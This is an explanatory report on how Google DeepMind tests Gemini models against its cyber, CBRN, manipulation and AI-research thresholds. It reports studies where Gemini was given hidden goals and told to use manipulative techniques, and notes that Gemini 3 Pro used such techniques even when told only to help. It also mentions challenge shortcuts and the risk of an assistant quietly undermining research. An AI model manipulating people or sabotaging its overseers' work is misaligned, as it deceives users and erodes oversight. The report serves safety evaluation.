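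*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) proposed a way to connect evaluation scores to the costs of an attack. All eight authors, including Dafoe and Flynn, worked at Google DeepMind. They argue that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is a sharp fall in the cost of the attack stages that have been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills. For example, an expert can take months to find an unknown flaw in a piece of software, which has helped to limit complex attacks to well-funded groups.

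### Finding the expensive steps

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted a set of typical attacks whose cost they could re-estimate as models improved, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

To fill it, the team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks. These seem to come largely from Google's records of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, so they are evidence of what attackers wanted help with, though many of the attempts may have failed. The team also used a database of major incidents and the breach investigations of Mandiant, Google's security firm. From these sources it chose seven patterns of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, the use of previously unknown flaws, and two kinds of attack on websites.

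The team next tried to find out which parts of an attack cost the most. It picked 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. It divided each into seven stages, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Ten of Google's attack specialists then estimated what it would take a security expert of median skill at Google to repeat each stage without AI tools, giving ranges for the days of work and other expenses. Two specialists covered each of seven attacks and could revise their figures after seeing each other's reasoning. One specialist covered each of the other six, and a colleague commented anonymously.

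Rodriguez and colleagues calculated labour costs using a salary of $500,000 and called a stage of an attack a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software | 36% | 9 of 13 |
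| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 of 13 |
| Command and control | Communicates with the captured machines | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 18% | 5 of 13 |

With so few attacks, a single one can change the results substantially. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the last stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share falls from 18% to 11%.

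For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used the same approach and also asked how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. The two estimates together give the cost that would remain:

remaining cost = sum over all stages of (the stage's share of the cost × the part of it that people still have to do)

If a model did all the weaponization work for free, an average attack would still cost 64% as much. If the model also did the reconnaissance and the final stage, just over a quarter of the cost would remain, a less than fourfold saving. Version 2.0 of the framework required a tenfold saving for the cyber CCL for high-impact attacks. On these averages, a model would have to fully automate five of the seven stages to achieve that. The averages cover very different attacks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the arithmetic is a good reason to test whole attacks as well as single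 steps.

The method has some limitations. Its reference attacker is a competent professional who can complete every stage of an attack given enough time. Many criminals can't complete some stages at any price they could pay. A model that supplies the missing skill makes the attack possible for them, which a percentage saving doesn't capture. The basket also consists of past attacks, whereas cheap AI might make new kinds worthwhile. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in this way and say they will keep updating the basket.

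### Fifty challenges and the first scores

Rodriguez and colleagues tested a model on the bottlenecks using 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside firm that had kept them private. This reduced the risk that the answers were in the model's training data. Some challenges tested whether the model could find and exploit flaws in a single machine or service. Others tested whether it could avoid detection, or whether it could combine several skills to reach a goal in a simulated network. The model received a goal, a description of the system and instructions for its tools, and could issue up to 30 commands.

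An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in commands, which ruined tasks with many steps, or repeated minor variations of generic strategies. The team concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at that time mostly helped them work faster and on a larger scale.

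The model succeeded 40% of the time at staying hidden and 30% of the time at developing malicious software, but only 11% of the time at gathering information and 6% of the time at exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues think it may have done better at staying hidden because those tasks depend less on long sequences of exact commands. They also point out that researchers had paid most attention to exploitation, so the usual tests could miss the help that a model gives elsewhere in an attack. Each skill had only a handful of challenges, though, so chance could account for part of the differences between skills.

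Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to give each model a "cost differential score", but their paper gives only success rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings. So at Google, cybersecurity experts have to judge how much money 11 flags would save an attacker when they review the results and decide whether a model has reached the CCL.

### Results from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Argon

Google turned this work into its "key skills" benchmark, which covers reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. V1 has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and appears to be the set in the 2025 paper. For v2, Google and the same outside firm built 13 challenges that each simulate a complete attack.

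| Model | Test | Result | Verdict on the cyber CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | The 50 challenges of the 2025 paper | 11 of 50, including 1 of 12 hard | None in the paper |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think | v1 | 6 of 12 hard (Google's figure for its 2.5 models) | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1 and v2 | v1: 11 of 12 hard; v2: 0 of 13 | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
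| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Additional tests, with and without Deep Think | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, no count given | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Assessment of October 2026 | "Significant step up" across the framework's domains | Google can't rule out that the model, without mitigations, is approaching the CCL |

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert in 2025. Google examined the model further and found that it hadn't reached the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 hard challenges, up from 1 for Gemini 2.0, but the actual progress was probably smaller than this suggests, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had at least three times as many attempts at each challenge and only one attempt had to succeed.

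Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 challenges, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More attempts can't explain this rise, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer, but its extra tools may have helped. On two of the 11 challenges, it found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the records, judged that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved to be cautious. That seems right for a safety test, where missing an ability is worse than overstating one. It also means that a sixth of the possible score depends on two human judgements.

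Google does not give the alert threshold for either model, so it is unclear what score triggers an alert. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold by solving 6 hard challenges, but Google writes that solving 11 "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", which suggests that fewer might not have been enough. Google rewrote the CCL and changed its assessment methods between the two models, so it may have raised the threshold too.

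Google's main evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CCL is the model's score of 0 out of 13 on v2. The v2 challenges cover all seven attack patterns from the 2025 paper and require the model to complete several stages in a row. They test much more directly than v1 whether a model reduces the skill and time an attack requires, because a criminal who has to do the missing stages himself still needs most of both. Google called the results preliminary.

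However, a model can make a lot of progress and still score zero on an all-or-nothing test. Suppose an attack has four equally hard, independent stages and a model gets 75 attempts at it. The table shows how the model's chance of completing the attack at least once depends on its success rate at each stage.

| Success rate at each stage | Chance of completing one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 75 attempts |
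|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 46% |
| 50% | 6% | 99% |

A model at 10% would almost certainly score zero on a set of such challenges, and one at 50% would solve nearly all of them. The score could therefore jump from zero to nearly perfect within a generation even if the model improved gradually. Reporting how many stages a model completed would give an earlier warning, much as milestones did in the tests of Gemini 1.0.

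Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but had trouble with hard ones. Google's cybersecurity team considered these findings consistent with its own.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger again, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the web edition of its model card. The slower Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of running it, and it showed no sign of greater ability even with a lot of computing power.

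Running costs matter because an attacker could spend the same money on more attempts with a cheaper mode. In a hypothetical example, the ordinary mode succeeds 10% of the time at $1 an attempt, and the slower mode succeeds 15% of the time at $5. For $5, an attacker could make five ordinary attempts and have a 41% chance of at least one success. A test that gave both modes the same number of attempts would wrongly rank the slower mode higher. Cost may matter less as computing gets cheaper, or when the attacker is a state, which would pay far more than a small gang.

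### The same ability as a product

By mid-2026 Google was also selling its models' cyber skills, and it published a different set of scores to help sell them. Google DeepMind (2026) described tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of a smaller model for security work, with its safety guardrails removed. Google's Big Sleep team had built a test around critical, hard-to-find flaws in very complex software such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. The security version did significantly better on this test than both the ordinary 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash. Google also tried it on the system that checks new code for Chrome, using undisclosed flaws so that the model couldn't have learned about them in training.

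A specialised version found flaws that general-purpose models in the same family missed, so the framework's tests of a general model may understate what someone with the weights could get it to do.

Google published similar figures when it introduced Argon. Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, a test of fixing security flaws, and tied for first place, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). The cloud-security company Wiz tested whether Argon could probe live web systems without seeing their source code. Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the systems, finding flaws and producing evidence that the flaws were real. Google also says that Argon found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw.

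None of these scores can show whether Argon has reached the cyber CCL, because repairing code is defensive work and finding a flaw is only part of an attack. But the Wiz test covers skills that attackers also need, so Google's safety staff have to treat a high score as a warning, even though the company presents it as a selling point. Google responded to that warning by giving the model first to a limited group of defenders.

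Google stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had not reached the CCL. In its safety report on Argon, Google says only that it can't rule out the model approaching that level without mitigations, so it can no longer base its case for release on the model being clearly too weak to be dangerous.

### When models outgrow a test

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it. A model that can barely do the tasks then gets the same score as one that can do them easily. The number of hard v1 challenges solved rose from 1 in March 2025 to 11 of 12 in November 2025, so Gemini 3.1 Pro could have solved only one more, however much stronger it was.

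Google anticipated that the old test would stop working and had v2 ready in time for Gemini 3 Pro. But the gap in difficulty between the two versions was wide. Gemini 3 Pro scored near the top of the old test and at the bottom of v2, so neither could measure a moderate improvement. Challenges of intermediate difficulty, or partial credit on v2, would have filled the gap.

Saturation also makes the results less informative. A model that can't develop a tool for a known flaw almost certainly can't run a whole attack, so low scores on isolated tasks are good evidence of safety. High scores are much weaker evidence of danger, since a model might complete every step separately and still fail to put them together. When a model solves nearly everything in v1, Google loses its simplest argument that the model is safe and has to rely on harder tests, expert judgement about costs, or its safeguards.

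Because Google has replaced its tests over time, readers also can't follow one measure from Gemini 1.0 to Argon. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, Google assessed the cyber skills of Gemini 2.5 Pro with both the 2024 tests by Phuong and colleagues and the newer ones by Rodriguez and colleagues. By Gemini 3 Pro, Google had retired the other cyber tests in its earlier model cards because they added little to the key skills benchmark. Dropping them saves effort. Google could still keep results comparable across models by running a few older models on every new test and publishing their scores, as it did for the 2.5 models on v1. For v2, it gave only Gemini 3 Pro's result.

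Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about Argon's safety report in general. He often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example involved sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users, rather than cyberattacks.

Outsiders also can't repeat the main tests. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reports in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) that the older suite was open-source, so anyone with access to the model could run it and compare results. The key skills challenges are private, which helps to keep them out of training data, but outsiders have to trust Google's account of how many attempts it made, which shortcuts it accepted and how its experts reached a verdict from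 the scores. The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro used their own tasks, so their agreement with Google supports the general conclusion but doesn't confirm the 11 out of 12 or the 0 out of 13. Another laboratory could check those figures only if Google or the firm that built the challenges let it run the same set on the same model.

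## Evaluations of weapons assistance and manipulation

Google's evidence on CBRN weapons assistance and manipulation is less direct than its evidence on cyber capabilities, so its experts have to infer more from it. In a cyber test, a model attacks a prepared system and succeeds if it finds the flag. Google can't run an equivalent test for CBRN weapons, because a realistic one would be dangerous in itself. It also can't let a model talk people into serious harm to see whether it succeeds.

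### How Google tests for help with weapons

Google DeepMind starts with a threat model, a scenario in which a particular kind of attacker uses Gemini to do severe harm. For Gemini 3 Pro, it based its scenarios on published research, case studies, surveys of experts and the judgement of its own specialists. It also estimated how much harm each scenario could cause. It calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, but it can still use them to decide which scenarios deserve the most attention.

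The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, which a program can mark. Google shuffles the answer options and asks each question repeatedly, so luck and the order of the options affect the score less. An attacker would need the kind of knowledge these questions test but also much more, so a low score is more informative than a high one, as with the isolated cyber tasks.

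Open-ended questions are closer to what an attacker might ask. Google writes them to represent attackers with different aims, resources and equipment. It checks whether the answers are accurate, whether they add anything to what is already on the web, and whether someone could act on them. An accurate answer can still be useless to an attacker if it only repeats an encyclopedia article or omits the steps that beginners get wrong.

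In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and work through a detailed scenario in stages. For each stage, they have a short summary of what a person could find on the internet without AI, and they try to get something more useful from the model. The result depends on how good the summary is. If it draws on an expert's searches, it may include sources that a beginner would never find, which would make the model's help look smaller than it is.

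Google's experts then consider all the results together and judge whether they can rule out additional expected harm at severe scale. Google gives no formula for turning the scores into a decision.

### What Gemini 3 Pro added to the web

Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, with a notable gain on the questions about cloning DNA. It didn't improve significantly on a virology test from the non-profit SecureBio, which covers fixing problems in complex laboratory procedures. The virology result is probably more relevant to uplift, because a beginner is likely to need the most help when something goes wrong.

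The model's answers to open-ended questions were mostly accurate, but they added little to what was on the web and lacked the detail that attackers with low or medium resources would need. The model helped mainly by saving time. Red-teamers reached a similar conclusion for biological, chemical and radiological threats.

Google treats saving an attacker time as a central danger in its cyber assessments but a minor one here. This is reasonable if the attacker is a beginner, who lacks essential skills that the reference attacker in the cyber work already has. Saving him time doesn't help him much if he still gets stuck without those skills.

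The argument is weaker for people with training. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save technically trained users time on chemical and biological tasks, but it gave less trained users minimal help and sometimes made them do worse. The framework no longer has a separate threshold for experts, so it's unclear how much saving time for a trained biologist with little money would count.

The nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, so Google's verdict in that area depended on their adding little to what was already on the web. Other outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. They thought its answers weren't actionable or complete enough for significant uplift. Google considered this consistent with its own findings, although the two groups seem to have disagreed about how actionable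 the nuclear answers were.

### The meaning of "cannot rule out"

When Google says it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it means that its evidence is inconclusive, and the model may well be below the CCL.

In an invented example, experts decide that a model would reach the CCL if it raised a beginner's chance of completing some task by 10 percentage points. A small trial finds a rise of 4 points, but it has so few participants that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 12. The best estimate is well below the CCL, but the experts can't rule out that the model has reached it. A larger trial of the same model might narrow the range to between 1 and 7, which would let them rule it out. If a test is saturated, Google may be unable to rule out that a model has reached the CCL, even if there is no good evidence that it has.

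Google has used different wording for the three models with the most detailed public CBRN findings.

| Model | Alert threshold reached? | CCL reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Yes | At first Google couldn't rule it out; it later concluded no |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | No, under the recalibrated threshold | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Not stated in the executive summary | Google can't rule out that the model, without mitigations, is approaching the CCL for biological information |

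Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on 1 August 2025. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Google reviewed the model because of "exceptional differences" from earlier ones and found that it may have reached the CBRN alert threshold. The Decoder took this to mean that the model could significantly help attackers with few resources, which is closer to the definition of the CCL. An alert means only that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment.

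In this case, though, Google had been unsure about the CCL as well. In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that it initially couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that "subsequent analysis confirmed" it hadn't. Google DeepMind didn't describe the analysis or say whether it had used the CCL's old wording or the new wording from version 3.0.

The finding on Argon is more limited in some ways. It covers biological information but not chemical, radiological or nuclear threats, and it concerns what the model can tell someone rather than what that person could then do. "Approaching" also suggests that the model is still below the CCL, which is when an alert threshold is meant to be triggered. But in the executive summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says the finding indicates "informational uplift with severe harm potential", which sounds more like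 the CCL itself. Google responded by adding mitigations.

Google also assessed Argon against the CBRN TCL. The summary doesn't list it among the thresholds Argon may be approaching. The TCL covers the same attackers and scenarios as the CCL but a smaller harm, so a model close to the CCL would normally have passed the TCL already.

### Why written answers can't settle the matter

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Without it, a person can fail even with correct instructions, just as a beginner with a correct bread recipe can ruin the loaf because he doesn't know how the dough should feel.

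Written tests can therefore overstate a model's uplift. Suppose a project requires a sound plan and then skilled practical work. Without AI, a beginner has a 20% chance of making the plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, so he succeeds 1% of the time. A model that raises his chance of making the plan to 80% would look impressive in a written test, but it would raise his overall chance to only 4%. Written tests can also understate uplift. If the same model could also help him work out what went wrong each day and fix it, his chance of carrying out the plan might rise from 5% to 20%, and his overall chance to 16%. Testers who asked only for plans would miss most of that increase.

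A human uplift trial measures the combined effect by giving some people a model and others only the internet. As of July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one such trial among seven AI companies, run by Anthropic, and none by Google DeepMind. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A trial with groups that small can detect only a large difference, and this one still tested only written answers. The institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* rated Google's account of its CBRN tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and Anthropic's account of Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed.

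Google later had better evidence from a randomised trial in which Panoplia Laboratories tested how much language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. The control group had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and helped to pay for it.

Google DeepMind cited the trial's preliminary results as part of its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro wouldn't give attackers enough uplift, but it published no figures from them. Google acknowledged that the participants had used older models and called the results a useful signal, which seems fair for Gemini 3 Pro. The results are a much poorer guide to Argon, which appeared 18 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

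### Why the manipulation threshold is still exploratory

Experts broadly agree on what a weapons catastrophe would be and can work backwards from it. Manipulation is harder to define, since advertising, politics and friendship all change what people believe and do. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google still calls its manipulation CCL exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

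In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, all at Google, define persuasion as any influence meant to change someone's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is the kind that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's right to decide. They call this process harm, and use outcome harm for cases where the attempt works and the person ends up worse off.

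The framework covers only outcome harm. Google DeepMind chose which outcomes to consider by focusing on the high-risk areas that its internal experts judged "least remote". It has alert thresholds for manipulation but hasn't said what result would reach one.

For the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, Google recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Google measured participants' opinions before and after, and recorded whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

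Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the cards did on most measures. The difference between the two models wasn't significant, and the results weren't close to the alert thresholds, so Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the CCL. But the study could have missed a moderate improvement. If half of the 421 chatbot users talked to each model, and about half of all those users changed their minds, the models' success rates would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

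Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its instructions were only to help the user decide. Google found no evidence that this made it more effective. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. They found a low rate of overtly harmful answers, but this testing doesn't show whether anyone would believe what the model wrote.

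### Ten thousand conversations and card readers

The 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues, which tested Gemini 3 Pro, was much larger than the 2024 persuasion studies. It had 10,101 participants, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. In each country, the team ran separate experiments on public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of shifting their view in a particular direction. In half of these conversations, the team told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the other half, it told the model not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

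The participants then gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, sometimes with their own money:

- **Public policy.** They could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** They divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small real bonus on their choice.
- **Health.** They compared two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could ask to see a health adviser and exchange some of their bonus for a trial supply.

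The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the team explained this to participants afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the model's side moved further in that direction, and as flipped if someone crossed 50 to the model's side. The table shows the statistically significant differences for the three countries combined.

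| Subject | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Signed or sought advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both chatbots beat the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative one did best | Both chatbots beat the cards | No significant difference | Both chatbots beat the cards |
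| Health | The chatbot without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards | The manipulative chatbot beat the other chatbot and the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The team measured the size of each effect with an odds ratio. If 40 of 100 chatbot users changed sides, the odds would be 40 to 60. If 25 of 100 card readers did, the odds would be 25 to 75. The odds ratio would then be 2, although only 1.6 times as many chatbot users as card readers changed sides.

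An odds ratio also doesn't measure how far anyone's beliefs moved. A participant who goes from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, while one who goes from 5 to 45 doesn't, although the second change is 20 times as large. Because the CCL concerns a model that can "substantially" change beliefs, a count of flips is a poor measure of it.

The chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The comparison group's health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the weaker health result. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

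Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or commit money, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons didn't separate the chatbot's effect from people's general readiness to agree, so they don't show that Gemini is more manipulative in India, but they are still a good reason not to rely on one country. Google's published assessment of Gemini 3 Pro used British participants and a petition-and-donation test, so it didn't cover finance, where the chatbot later did best.

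The team also used a language model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses from the chatbot with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of those from the chatbot without them. Yet the two chatbots were about equally effective on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, and attacks on an outside group with more change in belief. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

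A company therefore can't judge how effective a model is by counting manipulative phrases. The results also don't show how much of the effect came from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. They cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual information in a model's answers was a main driver of persuasion. A conversation may also hold people's attention better than six cards. Testing a third chatbot that discussed the subject with no hidden goal would have helped separate these explanations.

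### From a changed mind to severe harm

Argon's safety report has about eleven pages on the assessment against the manipulation CCL, more than on the CBRN and cyber assessments combined. Google says it can't rule out that Argon is approaching the CCLs for cyber attacks and biological information, but it doesn't say this about manipulation, so it apparently considers the model further from the manipulation CCL.

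Several steps separate any experimental finding from harm at severe scale. Suppose a campaign in a country with 10 million voters gets 5% of them to talk to its chatbot. The conversation changes the votes of 4% of those who talk to it, and a quarter of the changes last until election day. The campaign gains 5,000 votes, which could decide a very close race but not most others. If it reached half the voters with the same chatbot, it would gain 50,000.

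Google's experiments estimate a figure like the 4% in this example. They provide little information about the other figures, because the researchers paid people to take part and asked for their final view straight after the conversation. In real life, a manipulator has to get people's attention, and opponents, journalists and friends may undo the effect. Both would make the experiments overstate the danger. A weak effect can still do great harm if enough people talk to the model, and Akbulut and colleagues designed their study partly with that possibility in mind.

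The experiments are more useful for comparing models. If a new Gemini model changed twice as many minds as the last one under the same conditions, Google would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing how much harm would follow. An alert threshold could be based on such comparisons if Google kept the conditions the same and used enough participants to detect the change.

The experiments may also understate the danger. Akbulut and colleagues studied only text and didn't test highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. They also left out companionship and romance, where someone might talk to the same chatbot every day for months and come to trust it. Testing manipulation in such a relationship would be much harder to justify, because the researchers would have to let participants become attached to a chatbot meant to mislead them.

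## Evaluations of AI research automation and loss of control

AI research is the only activity covered by the framework that Google itself does every day. Google can therefore use evidence of its own progress, as well as test scores, to assess the two ML R&D thresholds, acceleration and automation.

These thresholds also have a different basis from the misuse ones, which depend on estimates of additional harm. Google DeepMind doesn't try to estimate the harm from automated AI research, because nothing like it has happened before. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it describes four main dangers:

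- Malicious groups could find it easier to develop dangerous AI.
- Researchers could come to rely on a capable assistant that subtly undermines their work.
- A large lead in automation could concentrate economic power or destabilise relations between countries.
- AI could improve faster than the people overseeing it can respond.

Most of these dangers involve well-resourced actors, while the weapons threshold concerns attackers with low or medium resources. Google set the two research thresholds at the levels where it judged stronger protections would be needed, rather than calculating them from an amount of harm. It expects acceleration and automation to appear together, but gave each its own threshold because either could increase some of the risks without the other.

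### Tests of research engineering

Google's main test in this domain has been RE-Bench, a public set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours. Google leaves out two that need internet access. In one of the other five, the model has to make a training script run faster.

Google ran Gemini 3 Pro on each task 24 times, for two hours per run. It then repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs and took the best score in each sample, which rewards a model that is usually mediocre but occasionally does very well.

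Taking the best result is fair when the model can measure its own success, for example by timing a script. In one task, on scaling laws, the model can't see its score, so Google used the average instead. A lot of real AI research is closer to the scaling-law task, because a team with 16 ideas for improving a large model may not know which one works until it has paid to try them at full size.

| Model | Average score (human solution = 1) | Google's finding |
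|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 1.04 | Substantially below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Think mode (February 2026) | 1.27 | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | None in the model card | Below the alert threshold |

Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google counts this as double the human score. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score of 1.27 covers the same five tasks, it averaged about 1.09 on the other four, so most of its lead over the human solutions came from this one task.

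Gemini 3 Pro had already matched the human solutions on average, yet Google placed it far below the alert threshold. The threshold must therefore be higher than 1.27. There is a reasonable case for setting it that high, because the tasks are short and self-contained, while research also requires choosing questions, interpreting confusing results and deciding what to try next.

Google argued that, because the tasks are narrow, a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. A high score is harder to interpret, as with the isolated cyber tasks. A model averaging 1.5 might be transforming Google's research or might only be very good at speeding up scripts.

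Google also reasoned that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't be substantially accelerating AI progress because it was below the warning level for automation. This doesn't follow, because a tool could make every researcher much more productive without being able to replace any team, which is one reason to have two thresholds.

By August 2026, Google was describing the gap in words. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model card for one of Google DeepMind's faster, cheaper models, reports that the model could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't link them into a whole research project without human help. This description is closer to the automation threshold than an average score is, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

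Scores on general software tests kept rising over the same months. On DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 48.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 65.3%. Argon reached 77.9%, according to BusinessToday's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. These scores suggest that models were quickly getting better at individual engineering tasks, though they don't measure steady progress in one kind of model, because Argon belongs to a more powerful line than the Flash models.

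### The company-wide assessment

For Argon, Google added what it calls a holistic assessment, which, according to Mowshowitz, examined how far Google DeepMind had automated its own ML R&D. This was separate from the usual assessment of the model against the two CCLs.

Google DeepMind reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. It also reports that some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

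BusinessToday reports that thousands of Google employees use Argon for coding, research and writing. The model found savings that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres, and its agents are helping to translate old programs, some with over 800,000 lines of code, into a newer programming language. It also helped to reduce the resources needed for some quantum algorithms by 40% compared with a published baseline. Google chose these examples to promote Argon, and none shows that the company is developing better AI models any faster.

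The two findings are compatible because a project can't go faster than its slowest parts allow. Suppose the steps of a research project happen one after another, and AI makes some of them ten times faster while the rest take as long as before:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time not automated + share automated ÷ 10)

| Share of the original working time that AI makes ten times faster | Overall speed-up |
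|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Automating the first quarter of the work barely changes the pace, while automating the last quarter more than triples it. Real projects are less tidy, since steps overlap and researchers often wait for computing time. Still, the pattern means that a lack of acceleration today is weak evidence about next year. The share of work already automated would give an earlier warning, so Google's second finding may be the more important one to track.

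What the remaining people do also matters. If they mainly check the models' work, they supervise the research but also slow it down. A company that wanted to go faster would then have a reason to remove the checks that protect it from an untrustworthy model.

### What would show that the acceleration threshold had been crossed

To conclude that a model had reached the acceleration CCL, Google would need evidence that AI progress had sped up substantially and that the model had caused the speedup.

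Shah and Farquhar say that ASAT worked with the research organisation Epoch on a method for combining many benchmarks into a single scale of overall ability, which Epoch now uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The team mainly wanted a way to tell whether progress was accelerating. If the best models had gained 10 points a year for several years and then began to gain 20, the change would be easy to see.

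The index can't show why it happened, though. Google might have bought more chips, hired more researchers or found one unusually good idea. The index also lags behind faster research, which has to produce a better model before anyone can measure the improvement.

Internal records could help establish the cause. Google could compare how long similar projects took before and after its researchers began using a model, or record how many experiments agents plan and run without help. It could also randomly assign some tasks to be done without AI. Such a trial would give the clearest evidence about separate tasks, but Google would also have to compare whole projects because, as the table shows, a large gain on separate tasks can produce a small gain overall.

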